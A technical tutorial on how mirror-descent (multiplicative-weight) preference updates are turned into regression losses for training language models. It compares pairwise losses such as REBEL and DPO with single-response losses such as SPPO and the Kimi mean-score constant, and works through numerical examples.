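# Implementing mirror-descent preference updates as supervised regression losses

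## The update and why it cannot be computed directly

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining on text. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a judge (a person, or a second model that predicts people's choices) compares them, and training shifts probability towards the responses the judge preferred. Developers often repeat the cycle with fresh responses from the newest model. Theory older than language models gives an exact formula for how each cycle should change the probabilities. Nobody can evaluate that formula for a full-sized language model, so practical methods turn it into a regression problem. They compute a numerical target for each sampled response and train the model until its probabilities roughly match.

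The theory treats the model as a policy π(y|x), a probability distribution over complete responses y to a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A round consists of sampling responses, scoring them and fitting the next policy, and π_t is the policy at the start of round t.

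Every response needs a score, which in the simplest setting comes from a reward function r(x,y), for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. When only comparisons are available, the basic quantity is the preference probability P(y ≻ y′|x), the chance that the judge picks y over y′. Many methods assume that a hidden reward generates these probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model, P(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). That assumption rules out cyclic preferences, which people sometimes have. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops it and scores a response by its win rate w_t(y), the probability that the judge prefers y to a response drawn from the current policy π_t. Unlike a reward, which stays fixed from round to round, the win rate changes with the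 policy because the responses y is compared against change, and this weakens the theoretical guarantees.

### Deriving the update

Each round trades a higher average score against staying close to the current policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_t) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Writing s(y) for the score, the next policy is the one that maximises

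Σ_y π(y|x) s(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The step size η sets how strongly each update follows the scores. Its inverse, which many papers write as τ or β, is the weight on the penalty for moving away from π_t. The scores stay fixed during the maximisation, so if they are win rates, the opponent remains π_t even as π varies.

To solve the problem, multiply the objective by η and gather everything under one logarithm. The result is −Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_t(y|x) exp(η s(y)))]. The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum,

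Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) exp(η s(y)),

repairs that and adds a term log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The objective, still multiplied by η, is now log Z(x) minus the KL divergence from π to the distribution

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η s(y)) / Z(x).

Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, this distribution is the unique maximiser and therefore the target policy for the round. Any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(π‖π_{t+1})/η. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use that identity to relate progress on the objective to distance from the exact update.

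Z(x) is the normalising constant, or partition function. Taking logarithms gives the equation that every regression loss in this family tries to satisfy:

log[π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η s(y) − log Z(x).

The left side is the log-ratio of the response. It takes little compute, because the language model only has to evaluate the response's tokens under the new weights and the old ones. On the right, we choose η and the judge provides s(y), so the difficult term is log Z(x). It has the same value for every response to a given prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes log Z(x) by η times that constant, which cancels the change in the scores and leaves the update the same. A response gains probability exactly when its score exceeds log Z(x)/η. This threshold lies between the average score under the current policy and the best score available, and it moves towards the best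 score as η grows.

### Where the rule comes from

The formula has been discovered by at least two routes. In machine learning, it comes from Littlestone and Warmuth's multiplicative weight-update rule for combining predictions. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) adapted that rule to a much wider class of decisions, and *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) applied it to repeated games. The learner keeps a weight on each move and plays moves in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each move's weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number below one and ℓ is that move's loss. If β = e^(−η) and ℓ is one minus the win rate, this is the update above, because normalisation absorbs the leftover factor e^(−η).

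Optimisation theory arrived at the same place through mirror descent, which Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, credit to Nemirovskij and Yudin's work of 1983 and a later paper by Beck and Teboulle. Mirror descent improves a linear approximation to the objective while charging for distance from the current point, and the user picks the measure of distance. Choosing KL divergence over probability distributions produces the multiplicative rule. Reinforcement learning researchers call the version for policies policy mirror descent. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, trace it to papers from 2019 and 2022 and note that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models trained them with a practical variant. (The word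 "descent" survives even though the policy climbs towards higher reward.)

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with current probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.7, and two copies of the same response tie at 0.5. No Bradley–Terry reward r can reproduce these preferences, because r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) would each have to equal log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, but they always sum to zero.

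The win rate of a is 0.5 × 0.5 against itself, plus 0.3 × 0.7 against b, plus 0.2 × 0.3 against c, which comes to 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.44 for b and 0.54 for c. The average of the three, weighted by the current probabilities, is 0.5, as it always is when a policy is compared with itself. The update with η = 10 is as follows.

| Response | Current probability | Win rate | exp(10 × win rate) | Product with current probability | New probability | Log-ratio |
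|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.52 | 181.3 | 90.6 | 0.569 | +0.129 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.44 | 81.5 | 24.4 | 0.153 | −0.671 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.54 | 221.4 | 44.3 | 0.278 | +0.329 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 159.4, so log Z ≈ 5.07, and a response gains probability if its win rate exceeds about 0.507. The probability of response b falls by roughly half. Response c has the highest win rate, so its probability grows by the largest factor, 1.39, but a remains the most likely response because it started well ahead.

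### What the exact update guarantees

With a fixed reward, the policy after t exact rounds is proportional to the starting model's probabilities times exp(tη r(x,y)), the same as after a single step of size tη. Huang and colleagues give the resulting bound: the latest policy's expected reward is within log C/(ηt) of the maximum, where C is the reciprocal of the starting model's probability of an optimal response, averaged over prompts. If that probability is one in a hundred for every prompt and η = 1, the shortfall drops below 0.1 after about 46 rounds. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, add that expected reward never falls from one exact round to the next.

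Win rates define a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each wants the judge to prefer their policy's responses. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Here it equals twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate against that policy exceeds one half. In the example, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3, since every response then wins half its comparisons.

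Wu and colleagues prove that if every round carries out the update exactly, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, then the average of the policies from T rounds has a duality gap of order 1/√T. Their proof rests on a theorem from *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), a later paper by Freund and Schapire, which bounds the learner's total loss by that of any fixed strategy plus a charge for how far that strategy lies from the starting point. In self-play the learner loses exactly half the time in every round. Putting one half on the left of the inequality and rearranging, one finds that no opponent can beat the average policy with probability above

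1/2 + η/4 + C/(ηT),

where C now stands for the largest KL divergence between a competing policy and the starting policy. The term in η is the cost of large steps, and the last term is the cost of having started far away. Setting η = 2√(C/T) balances them, for a duality gap of at most 2√(C/T).

The bound requires more rounds than its rate suggests because C, which Wu and colleagues describe as large but finite, can be as large as the negative log-probability of a complete response. If the starting model gives a strong 500-token response an average log-probability of −1 per token, then C is 500, and it takes 200,000 rounds for the bound on the duality gap to fall to 0.1. Their experiments ran for three rounds, where the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The theorem is a reason to think the update points in a sensible direction, but it cannot explain results after a handful of rounds.

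It also concerns the average policy, and the latest policy can behave quite differently. Averaging the log-ratio equation over a, b and c with equal weights shows that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy changes by log Z − η/2 in each round. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least η times the average win rate, which is η/2. So in this game every exact update, at any step size, moves the policy further from equilibrium unless all three win rates are already equal. The first round raises the divergence from 0.070 to 0.141 and the duality gap from 0.08 to about 0.17. The new policy loses to c 58% of the time, and the probability of a, which had just grown, will shrink next because its win rate is now 0.475. With small steps the policies circle the equilibrium and their average settles near it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*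 (2021) reports an extreme form of this behaviour in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where play concentrates on deterministic strategies rather than the equilibrium's even mixture.

Using the average policy would mean keeping the model from every round and choosing one at random for each prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object to the enormous storage and computation this requires, and developers usually keep only the latest model. To make the latest policy converge, Lang and colleagues add a permanent pull towards a fixed reference policy. They prove convergence at rate 1/t, but to the equilibrium of a game that includes the pull. Chen and colleagues avoid that bias with an "optimistic" update that takes an extra look-ahead step, provided the original game has an equilibrium that gives every response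 some probability. Both results, like the theorem for the average, assume that one can compute the update.

### Why a language model cannot apply it

The whole calculation in the example fits in a table with three rows. In a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt x, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^450 responses of exactly 100 tokens alone. Z(x) is also an expectation under the current policy, so sampling can estimate it, but a few samples may miss the rare high-scoring responses that contribute most when η is large.

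Knowing Z(x) would not be enough. Response probabilities cannot be set individually because they all depend on the same network weights, so an adjustment that raises one response also changes many others. The target may not be realisable, meaning that no setting of the weights produces it. It cannot be imposed token by token either. Under the exact target, the probability of the next token equals its current probability times the expected value of exp(η s(y)) over all ways of finishing the response after that token, divided by the same expectation before the token. Wu and colleagues write this as a recursion over every possible continuation, which is the original sum in another form.

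The update also needs a score for every possible response, and most of those scores are missing. Freund and Schapire assumed a learner who sees, after each round, the loss that every available move would have incurred. A judge of language model output sees only the sampled responses, which numbered five per prompt in the main experiments of Wu and colleagues. Even for those five, the win rate was an estimate, because it is defined as an average over all the opponent's possible responses and only the same five were available as opponents.

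One approach is gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective itself, which is roughly what the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO do. The other is to train the network to satisfy the log-ratio equation on sampled responses. A regression of this kind would reproduce the exact update if it achieved zero error on every possible response, as Gao and colleagues show for their squared loss on pairs. Real regressions differ from this ideal in four ways. First, log Z(x) is unknown, so the loss must either cancel it by comparing two responses or replace it with an estimate or a fixed number. Second, judges often return only a winner, so a label of one or zero replaces a preference probability or a win rate. Third, the loss is computed only on sampled responses, so the probabilities of all the others depend on how the network generalises. Fourth, gradient descent stops after a limited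 number of steps, so even the sampled equations are only partly solved when the next round begins.

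## Removing the normalising constant by comparing two responses

Since log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting the log-ratio equation for one response, y′, from the equation for another, y, removes it:

log[π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − log[π_{t+1}(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)] = η [s(y) − s(y′)].

The left side is the log-ratio gap, and we can compute both sides from four response probabilities and two scores. In the three-response example, the gap between a and c is 0.129 − 0.329 = −0.2, which matches 10 × (0.52 − 0.54). Equivalently, the update multiplies the odds of y against y′ by exp(η[s(y) − s(y′)]). If two summaries score 2.0 and 1.4 and η = 1, the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other grow by a factor of e^0.6, about 1.8.

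Rafailov and colleagues had already used this cancellation in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on labelled pairs. Gao and colleagues apply it in every round and fit the equation by least squares. Their algorithm, REBEL, minimises

L(π) = E[(gap_π(y,y′) − η[s(y) − s(y′)])²],

where gap_π is the log-ratio gap with the trained policy π in place of π_{t+1}. Their paper divides the gap by η instead of multiplying the scores by it. That rescales the loss by 1/η² and does not move its minimum.

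### The algorithm

REBEL takes four inputs: a reward function, a class of policies (in practice, all the settings of one network's weights), a step size η and a base distribution μ that supplies the second response in each pair. It starts from a policy, typically a model already fine-tuned on example responses, and then repeats two steps.

For each prompt x, the algorithm first draws a response y from the current policy π_t and another, y′, from μ, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. It then scores both with the reward function. Gao and colleagues set μ = π_t in most of their experiments, so the model wrote both responses.

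The second step is the regression, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights of π to reduce the sum of squared errors over the collected triples (x, y, y′). The probabilities under π_t stay fixed, so they can be computed once and stored. When the step begins, π equals π_t, so every gap is zero and each triple contributes η²[s(y) − s(y′)]² to the loss. When it ends, the new weights define π_{t+1}, and the loop repeats with new responses.

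There is little else to implement. PPO usually keeps four large models in memory: the policy, a reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts rewards. REBEL drops the value network and the clipping rule that PPO uses to limit its steps. It can also use win rates as scores. Wu and colleagues note that REBEL then resembles their own method, SPPO, except that REBEL cancels log Z(x) while SPPO replaces it with a constant.

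### Why zero loss on every pair gives the exact update

Suppose a policy π satisfies the gap equation for every pair of responses to a prompt. Pick any response y₀ and hold it fixed while y varies. Rearranging the equation gives

log[π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η s(y) + {log[π(y₀|x) / π_t(y₀|x)] − η s(y₀)}.

The expression in braces does not involve y. Call it −c(x) and exponentiate:

π(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η s(y)) e^(−c(x)).

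Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 on the left, because π is a probability distribution, and Z(x)e^(−c(x)) on the right. So c(x) = log Z(x), and π is the exact update.

This does not require computing Z(x), because a language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, which fixes the one number the gaps leave undetermined. But the argument has to cover every response. Sun and Aggarwal (2025), in their lecture notes on REBEL, *RL via Regressing Relative Rewards*, state the condition as zero expected loss together with a π_t that gives every response nonzero probability. Gao and colleagues call accuracy at every response an extremely strong assumption, well beyond what supervised learning can guarantee, and their own error bound assumes only a small average error on the kind of pairs used in training.

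### Pairing is the same as fitting the best constant

It might seem that REBEL avoids the constant while other methods estimate it. In fact the squared pair loss contains an implicit estimate. To see this, define the residual of a single response as

h(y) = η s(y) − log[π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)].

Under the exact update, h(y) equals log Z(x) for every y. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this property generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, and use the variance of h over sampled responses as a loss. They prove that the exact solution is the only policy with zero variance, provided the sampler gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce.

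REBEL's error on a pair is, up to sign, h(y) − h(y′). If y and y′ are independent draws from π_t, then h(y) and h(y′) have the same mean m, and

E[(h(y) − h(y′))²] = E[(h(y) − m)²] + E[(h(y′) − m)²] = 2 Var(h),

since the cross term averages to zero. A loss on single responses with an adjustable constant c for the prompt behaves the same way:

E[(h(y) − c)²] = Var(h) + (m − c)².

The single-response loss is smallest at c = m, where it equals Var(h). The pair loss is therefore exactly twice the single-response loss with the best constant for each prompt. At the start of the round in the three-response example, the residuals are 5.2, 4.4 and 5.4, their variance under π_t is 0.16, and the average squared difference between two draws is 0.32.

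Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, works out what the best constant is. In the notation used here,

m = η × (average score under π_t) + KL(π_t‖π).

When training begins, the KL term is zero, so the implicit estimate of log Z(x) is η times the average score, or 5 in the example. As π approaches the target, the KL term grows to 0.071 and the estimate rises to 5.071, the true value of log Z(x).

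The identity changes if y comes from π_t and y′ is drawn independently from a different distribution μ. The expected pair loss is then the variance of h under π_t, plus its variance under μ, plus the squared difference between the two means. All three terms are still zero at the exact update.

Zhang shows that the all-pairs loss for more than two responses per prompt can be computed without listing the pairs. Subtracting the group's average residual from each residual and squaring gives the same loss up to a fixed factor, and the computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of responses. If a prompt has only one response, its residual equals the group average, so the loss is zero whatever the policy. Pairing therefore requires at least two responses to every prompt. Generating two short summaries takes little compute, but Zhang is concerned with agents whose single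 attempts take minutes and involve calls to outside tools.

Discarding the constant can also have a statistical drawback. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of regression for learning reward functions, where an arbitrary offset for each prompt plays a role similar to log Z(x). Regressing on differences removed the bias caused by the offsets but could increase the variance of the estimates, and with linear models neither method was better in general. The paper studies reward learning, not policy updates, but the trade-off suggests that if an accurate value for log Z(x) is available, using it might work better than cancelling it.

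### The second response as a baseline

Pairing has another benefit, which shows up in the first gradient step of a round. The gap is still zero at that point, so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−2η [s(y) − s(y′)] [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)].

A descent step raises the log-probability of the higher-scoring response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the difference between their scores. Sun and Aggarwal identify this as leave-one-out REINFORCE, a known reinforcement learning update. Plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's score. The leave-one-out version first subtracts the average score of the other responses drawn for the same prompt. With two responses, that average is the other response's score.

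Subtracting s(y′) reduces the noise in the gradient estimate for y without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the two draws are independent and ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero under π, since that average is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Suppose two equally likely responses have scores 11 and 10, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds between them. The plain REINFORCE estimate is 5.5 if the first response is drawn and −5 if the second is, so its mean is 0.25, which correctly favours the first response, but its variance is about 27.6. With the score of a second draw as the baseline, the estimate is 0.5 when the draws differ and 0 when they coincide. The mean is still 0.25, but the variance falls to 0.06. Averaging two plain estimates, which uses as many samples, would reduce the variance only to 13.8.

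(Gao and colleagues find the same baseline in a more elaborate step that links REBEL to the natural policy gradient.)

After the first step, the second response does more than reduce noise. The policy has moved but the samples still come from π_t, so the average of ∇log π(y|x) under π_t is no longer zero. Tang and colleagues warn that subtracting a baseline then changes the expected gradient. This change makes the method work on old data. In a small simulation with responses drawn from the reference policy, their variance loss converged to the optimal policy, whereas ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. Flet-Berliac (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, also stresses the choice of baseline for a closely related pairwise loss. The language model company Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that it used this pairwise loss to train its Command A model, with two or more responses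 per prompt.

### What a few pairs leave undetermined

The guarantees that the loss recovers the exact update and that the implicit constant converges both require the loss to cover every response. In practice, training uses only a few responses per prompt. The regression then determines the differences between those responses' log-probabilities, but not a constant added to all of them.

Suppose the only training pair in the three-response example is (a, c), with the same win rates and η = 10. The current odds of a against c are 2.5, and the target gap of −0.2 lowers them to about 2.05. Any policy with those odds has zero loss, however much probability it gives to b. The table shows the exact update beside two other policies with zero loss.

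| | Current policy | Exact update | Fits (a, c), b inflated | Fits (a, c), gradient descent on separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.569 | 0.250 | 0.465 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.153 | 0.628 | 0.308 |
| c | 0.200 | 0.278 | 0.122 | 0.227 |
| Win rate against current policy | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.500 |

The third policy, (0.25, 0.63, 0.12) to two decimals, has zero training loss, but it more than doubles the probability of the worst response and lowers the probabilities of a and c. It loses to the policy it was meant to improve on.

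Gradient descent would not usually produce such an extreme result here. If each response has its own adjustable parameter (a logit, from which the softmax function computes the probabilities), the loss on (a, c) does not depend on b's parameter. Descent lowers a's parameter and raises c's by the same amount, and ends at the policy in the last column. That policy is harmless but no better than the old one, because the pair contained no information about b, where most of the improvement lay. In a language model, responses share weights, so the level depends on how changes made for the sampled responses affect everything else the model might write.

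Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, replace the variance of h with log E[exp(h)] − E[h], which equals half the variance when the residuals are close together. On a sampled group, this loss is also zero whenever all the residuals are equal, whatever their shared value, so the problem does not come from squaring the error.

### The dispute over the level

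Wu and colleagues' main argument against pairwise losses is that training on pairs may widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred one more likely, particularly when each prompt has only one pair. They cite experiments by Pal and colleagues in which DPO lowered the rejected response's probability and barely changed the preferred one's.

Others have found the same weakness in DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls it likelihood underdetermination. It attributes the tendency of both probabilities to fall to forgetting during training, and notes that once the gap is wide enough nothing in the loss pulls them back up. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, put the trouble in terms of counting: there are two probabilities to learn and one equation. In their example, the reference model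 gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and the loss is zero whenever the winner becomes 20 times as likely as the loser. The pair (0.4, 0.02) meets that condition, with both responses gaining. So does (0.004, 0.0002), with both losing. (The paper prints 0.001 for the winner in the second case, which is a slip, since it gives a ratio of only 5.)

SPPO's remedy is to give each response its own target. Let u and v be the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, each divided by η. (Wu and colleagues call them a and b, letters that the example already uses for responses.) If the judge's verdict counts as certain, the winner's score is 1 and the loser's is 0, and the pairwise squared loss is

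(u − v − 1)².

For a single pair, the SPPO loss is

(u − ½)² + (v + ½)².

The pairwise loss is zero wherever u − v = 1, while the SPPO loss is zero only at u = ½, v = −½. For example, if η = 1 and the winner's probability falls by a factor of about 7.4 while the loser's falls by a factor of about 20, then u = −2 and v = −3. The gap u − v is 1, so the pairwise loss is zero, but the SPPO loss is 12.5.

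Expanding the squares shows exactly what the second loss adds:

(u − ½)² + (v + ½)² = ½(u − v − 1)² + ½(u + v)².

The SPPO pair loss is half the pairwise loss plus a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios, u + v. Asadi and colleagues arrived at nearly the same penalty while trying to fix DPO. One version of their fix adds a penalty to the DPO loss for any change in the sum of the two log-probabilities, which equals u + v. They report better results than plain DPO on two datasets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. This is evidence that controlling this sum helps when the only training data is a fixed set of labelled pairs. It does not show that REBEL, which trains on score differences and draws new responses each round, has the same problem to the same degree.

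Wu and colleagues also attribute SPPO's advantage over IPO, which uses the pairwise squared loss, to their separate targets. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because SPPO estimated each win rate from several responses while IPO learned from one pair at a time.

The proof given earlier shows that pairwise losses need no extra term if the pairs cover every response, because normalisation then determines the level. The pairs do not have to include every combination. In the example, adding (a, b) to (a, c) links all three responses and leaves the exact update as the only solution.

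For a language model, the reply is correct in principle but helps little in practice. If the training pairs link only a subset of the responses, zero loss gives each of them the right share of the subset's total probability, but that total can be anything up to one. Five responses of 500 tokens, each with an average log-probability of −1 per token, have a combined probability of about e^(−498). All five could become about e^498 times more likely, or their probabilities could fall towards zero, without violating normalisation.

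Unlike a fixed dataset, fresh sampling offers some protection against probability leaking to poor responses. If it leaks in one round, the model will write those responses more often in the next, and the judge will evaluate them. If the next round started from the inflated policy in the table, random pairs would include b 86% of the time, and its win rate would be 0.47, well below the 0.60 for a.

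Another problem with SPPO's remedy is that the winner of a comparison should not always gain probability. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observes that a winning response may be worse than what the model already produces, in which case raising its probability does harm. Conversely, the loser should sometimes gain. Responses a and c both gain under the exact update, so a's probability should rise even when c beats it. The constraint proposed by Asadi and colleagues prevents the two from rising together because it forces their probabilities to move in opposite directions.

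SPPO's targets are approximately correct only on average. Over many opponents drawn from π_t, response a wins 52% of the time, so its average target log-ratio is 10 × (0.52 − 0.5) = 0.2, not far from the exact value of 0.129. After a single loss to c, its target is 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5. Both methods therefore do worse when comparisons are scarce. The pairwise loss doesn't determine the level of the log-ratios, and the two-term loss sets it from a noisy label and an assumed constant, the ½ in each term. That ½ stands for log Z(x)/η, which pairing was meant to avoid.

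## Estimating or replacing the normalising constant for single responses

Any method that fits one response at a time needs a value for log Z(x), and SPPO's ½ is only one of the substitutes in use. If c(x) is the number a method uses, its loss is

L_c(π) = E[(log[π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η s(y) + c(x))²],

with y drawn from π_t. When c(x) = log Z(x), the exact update is the only policy with zero loss, provided π_t gives every response some probability. Unlike a pair loss, this one sets a level for each response separately. It also works when a prompt has a single response, as when a user gives one answer a thumbs-up.

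### Estimating the constant from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(η s(y)) under the current policy, so the natural estimate is the same average over sampled responses. Wu and colleagues begin with this version of SPPO. They draw K responses as opponents for estimating win rates, then B more to estimate Z(x), which takes on the order of KB comparisons per prompt. They replace the estimate of Z(x) with a constant before running any experiments.

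Xu and colleagues study a cheaper estimate, which reuses the group of n responses already drawn for the prompt. For response i it is

c_i = log[(1/(n−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(η s(y_j))].

The sum leaves out response i so that its own score does not affect the constant subtracted from it.

This estimate converges to log Z(x) as n grows, but for small n it is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The error is worst when rare responses contribute most of Z(x). For example, if a model solves a mathematics problem 5% of the time, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η = 10, then Z = 0.95 + 0.05e^10, about 1,102, and log Z is 7.0. Correct answers account for 99.9% of that sum. But fifteen sampled responses contain no correct answer 46% of the time, and the estimate is then log 1 = 0. Over all possible draws, the estimate averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 3.8.

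### The mean score as a substitute

The loss used for the Kimi models avoids the exponential by setting c(x) to η s̄(x), where s̄(x) is the average score under π_t. The target for each response is then η times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. In practice, a group average replaces s̄(x). Huang and colleagues trace the earliest uses of this kind of loss to the reports on Kimi K1.5 and K2.

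The error in this shortcut has an exact expression. Take the log-ratio equation, log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = η s(y) − log Z(x), and average both sides over responses drawn from π_t. The left side becomes −KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) and the right side becomes η s̄(x) − log Z(x), so

log Z(x) − η s̄(x) = KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}).

Zhang derives the same identity for a general sampler and score. It implies that the mean score underestimates the log normalising constant by the KL divergence from the current policy to the target, so substituting the mean is exact only when the update would leave the policy unchanged.

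In the three-response example, the gap is 5.071 − 5 = 0.071, which is small because the win rates are close together. When η is small, the gap is roughly half the variance of η s(y). For scores between 0 and 1, it never exceeds η²/8. On the mathematics problem, the gap is 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5, but it would be 0.03 with η = 1.

SPPO's constant is the same shortcut. When two responses come from the same policy, swapping their names changes nothing, so the average of P(y ≻ y′|x) equals the average of P(y′ ≻ y|x). The two averages sum to one, so each is ½. The average win rate of a policy against itself is therefore exactly ½ for every prompt, whatever the judge's preferences, and η/2 is η times the mean score. SPPO has the advantage of knowing this average without sampling. (Zhang notes that a related method, GPO, sets the constant to zero. That too is the mean, if GPO's preference scores change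 sign when the two responses swap places.)

Wu and colleagues justify η/2 differently, by working out log Z(x) in two extreme cases with many equally likely responses. If every comparison is an independent coin flip, all the win rates approach ½ and log Z(x) approaches η/2, but then there is nothing to learn, as the identity requires. If the judge instead ranks the responses in a strict order, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z(x) approaches log[(e^η − 1)/η]. For η = 1 this limit is 0.54, close to the 0.5 given by η/2, but for η = 10 it is 7.7, while η/2 is 5.

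The SPPO experiments used η = 1,000, where the strict ordering gives a constant of about 993 instead of SPPO's 500. Under the exact update, only responses with win rates above 0.993 would gain probability, while SPPO's targets are positive for every response that wins more than half its comparisons. Many of these targets are also unreachable. The best of five responses can have an estimated win rate of up to 0.9 (one tie with itself and four wins), which gives a target log-ratio of 400. If its current log-probability is −250, it can gain at most 250, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. At this step size, the target can only indicate whether to raise or lower a response's probability. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning the constant as a hyperparameter and acknowledge that a constant reduces variance only when it is close to the true value.

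### What the regression fits when the constant is too low

The new probabilities have to sum to one, so the responses' log-ratios cannot move freely. If they could, a wrong constant would shift all of them by the same amount. If every response met its mean-score target, the probabilities would add up to 1.07 in the three-response example and 669 on the mathematics problem. The regression's solution is therefore a compromise, which Xu and colleagues derive.

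Let ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_t(y|x), the factor by which a response's probability changes. The problem is to minimise half the average of (log ρ(y) − η[s(y) − s̄])² under π_t, subject to the average of ρ(y) being 1. Introducing a multiplier κ for that constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

log ρ(y) = η[s(y) − s̄] − κρ(y).

The exact update would subtract the same amount from every target, whereas this solution subtracts κρ(y), which is larger for responses that gain probability and smaller for those that lose it. Averaging the equation under π_t shows that κ equals KL(π_t‖π), the divergence from the current policy to the fitted one.

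Since ρ(y) appears on both sides, solving for it requires the Lambert W function, which is the inverse of w ↦ we^w. Multiplying the exponentiated equation through by κ puts it in the form κρe^(κρ) = κe^(η[s − s̄]), and therefore

log ρ(y) = η[s(y) − s̄] − W(κ exp(η[s(y) − s̄])).

Xu and colleagues also show that this policy is the exact solution of a different problem. It maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) s(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) − (κ/2η) χ²(π‖π_t),

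where χ²(π‖π_t) is the average of (ρ(y) − 1)² under π_t. The chi-squared term grows with the square of the ratio, so it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL term does. Replacing log Z(x) with the mean score thus amounts to adding a penalty that appears nowhere in the code. Researchers have deliberately used the same mixture of penalties elsewhere: a 2024 method called χPO adds it to preference optimisation to keep the policy from exploiting errors in its training data.

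In the three-response example, κ is 0.064 and the fitted probabilities of a, b and c are 0.568, 0.159 and 0.273. The exact update gives 0.569, 0.153 and 0.278, so the shortcut makes little difference in this example at η = 10.

On the mathematics problem, the exact update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 20 and raises the success rate from 5% to 99.9% in one round. With the mean-score constant and unlimited samples, the regression multiplies that probability by only 11.3, and the success rate rises to 57%. This shortfall shrinks as successes become common, so a second round of the same regression raises the success rate from 57% to 99.8%.

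Xu and colleagues give formulas for 0/1 rewards in the limit of large η. With success rate p, the exact update multiplies the probability of an incorrect answer by about e^(−η)/p, while the mean-score regression multiplies it by about e^(−ηp). The mean-score regression therefore slows learning most on prompts that the model rarely gets right. Its formula is a rough approximation when ηp is small. For the mathematics problem, it gives 0.61, while solving the equation directly gives 0.46.

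The extra penalty remains when η is large. As the KL weight 1/η goes to zero, the weight on the chi-squared term tends to p(1 − p)/2. This weight is small when p is small, but moving all the probability onto correct answers then requires a large ratio, 1/p, and the full penalty for doing so is (1 − p)²/2. When p is 0.05, the penalty is 0.45, compared with a reward gain of 0.95.

### Sixteen responses per prompt

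The exact constant would be the better choice if we knew it. With few samples we don't, and the two methods produce very different targets. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to the same problem, with p = 0.05 and η = 10, and we compute each response's constant from the other 15.

| Correct answers among 16 | Probability | Estimated log Z: target for a correct answer | Estimated log Z: target for an incorrect answer | Mean score: target for a correct answer | Mean score: target for an incorrect answer |
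|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 10 | −7.29 | 10 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.71 | −7.98 | 9.33 | −1.33 |
| Unlimited samples | – | 2.99 | −7.01 | 9.50 | −0.50 |

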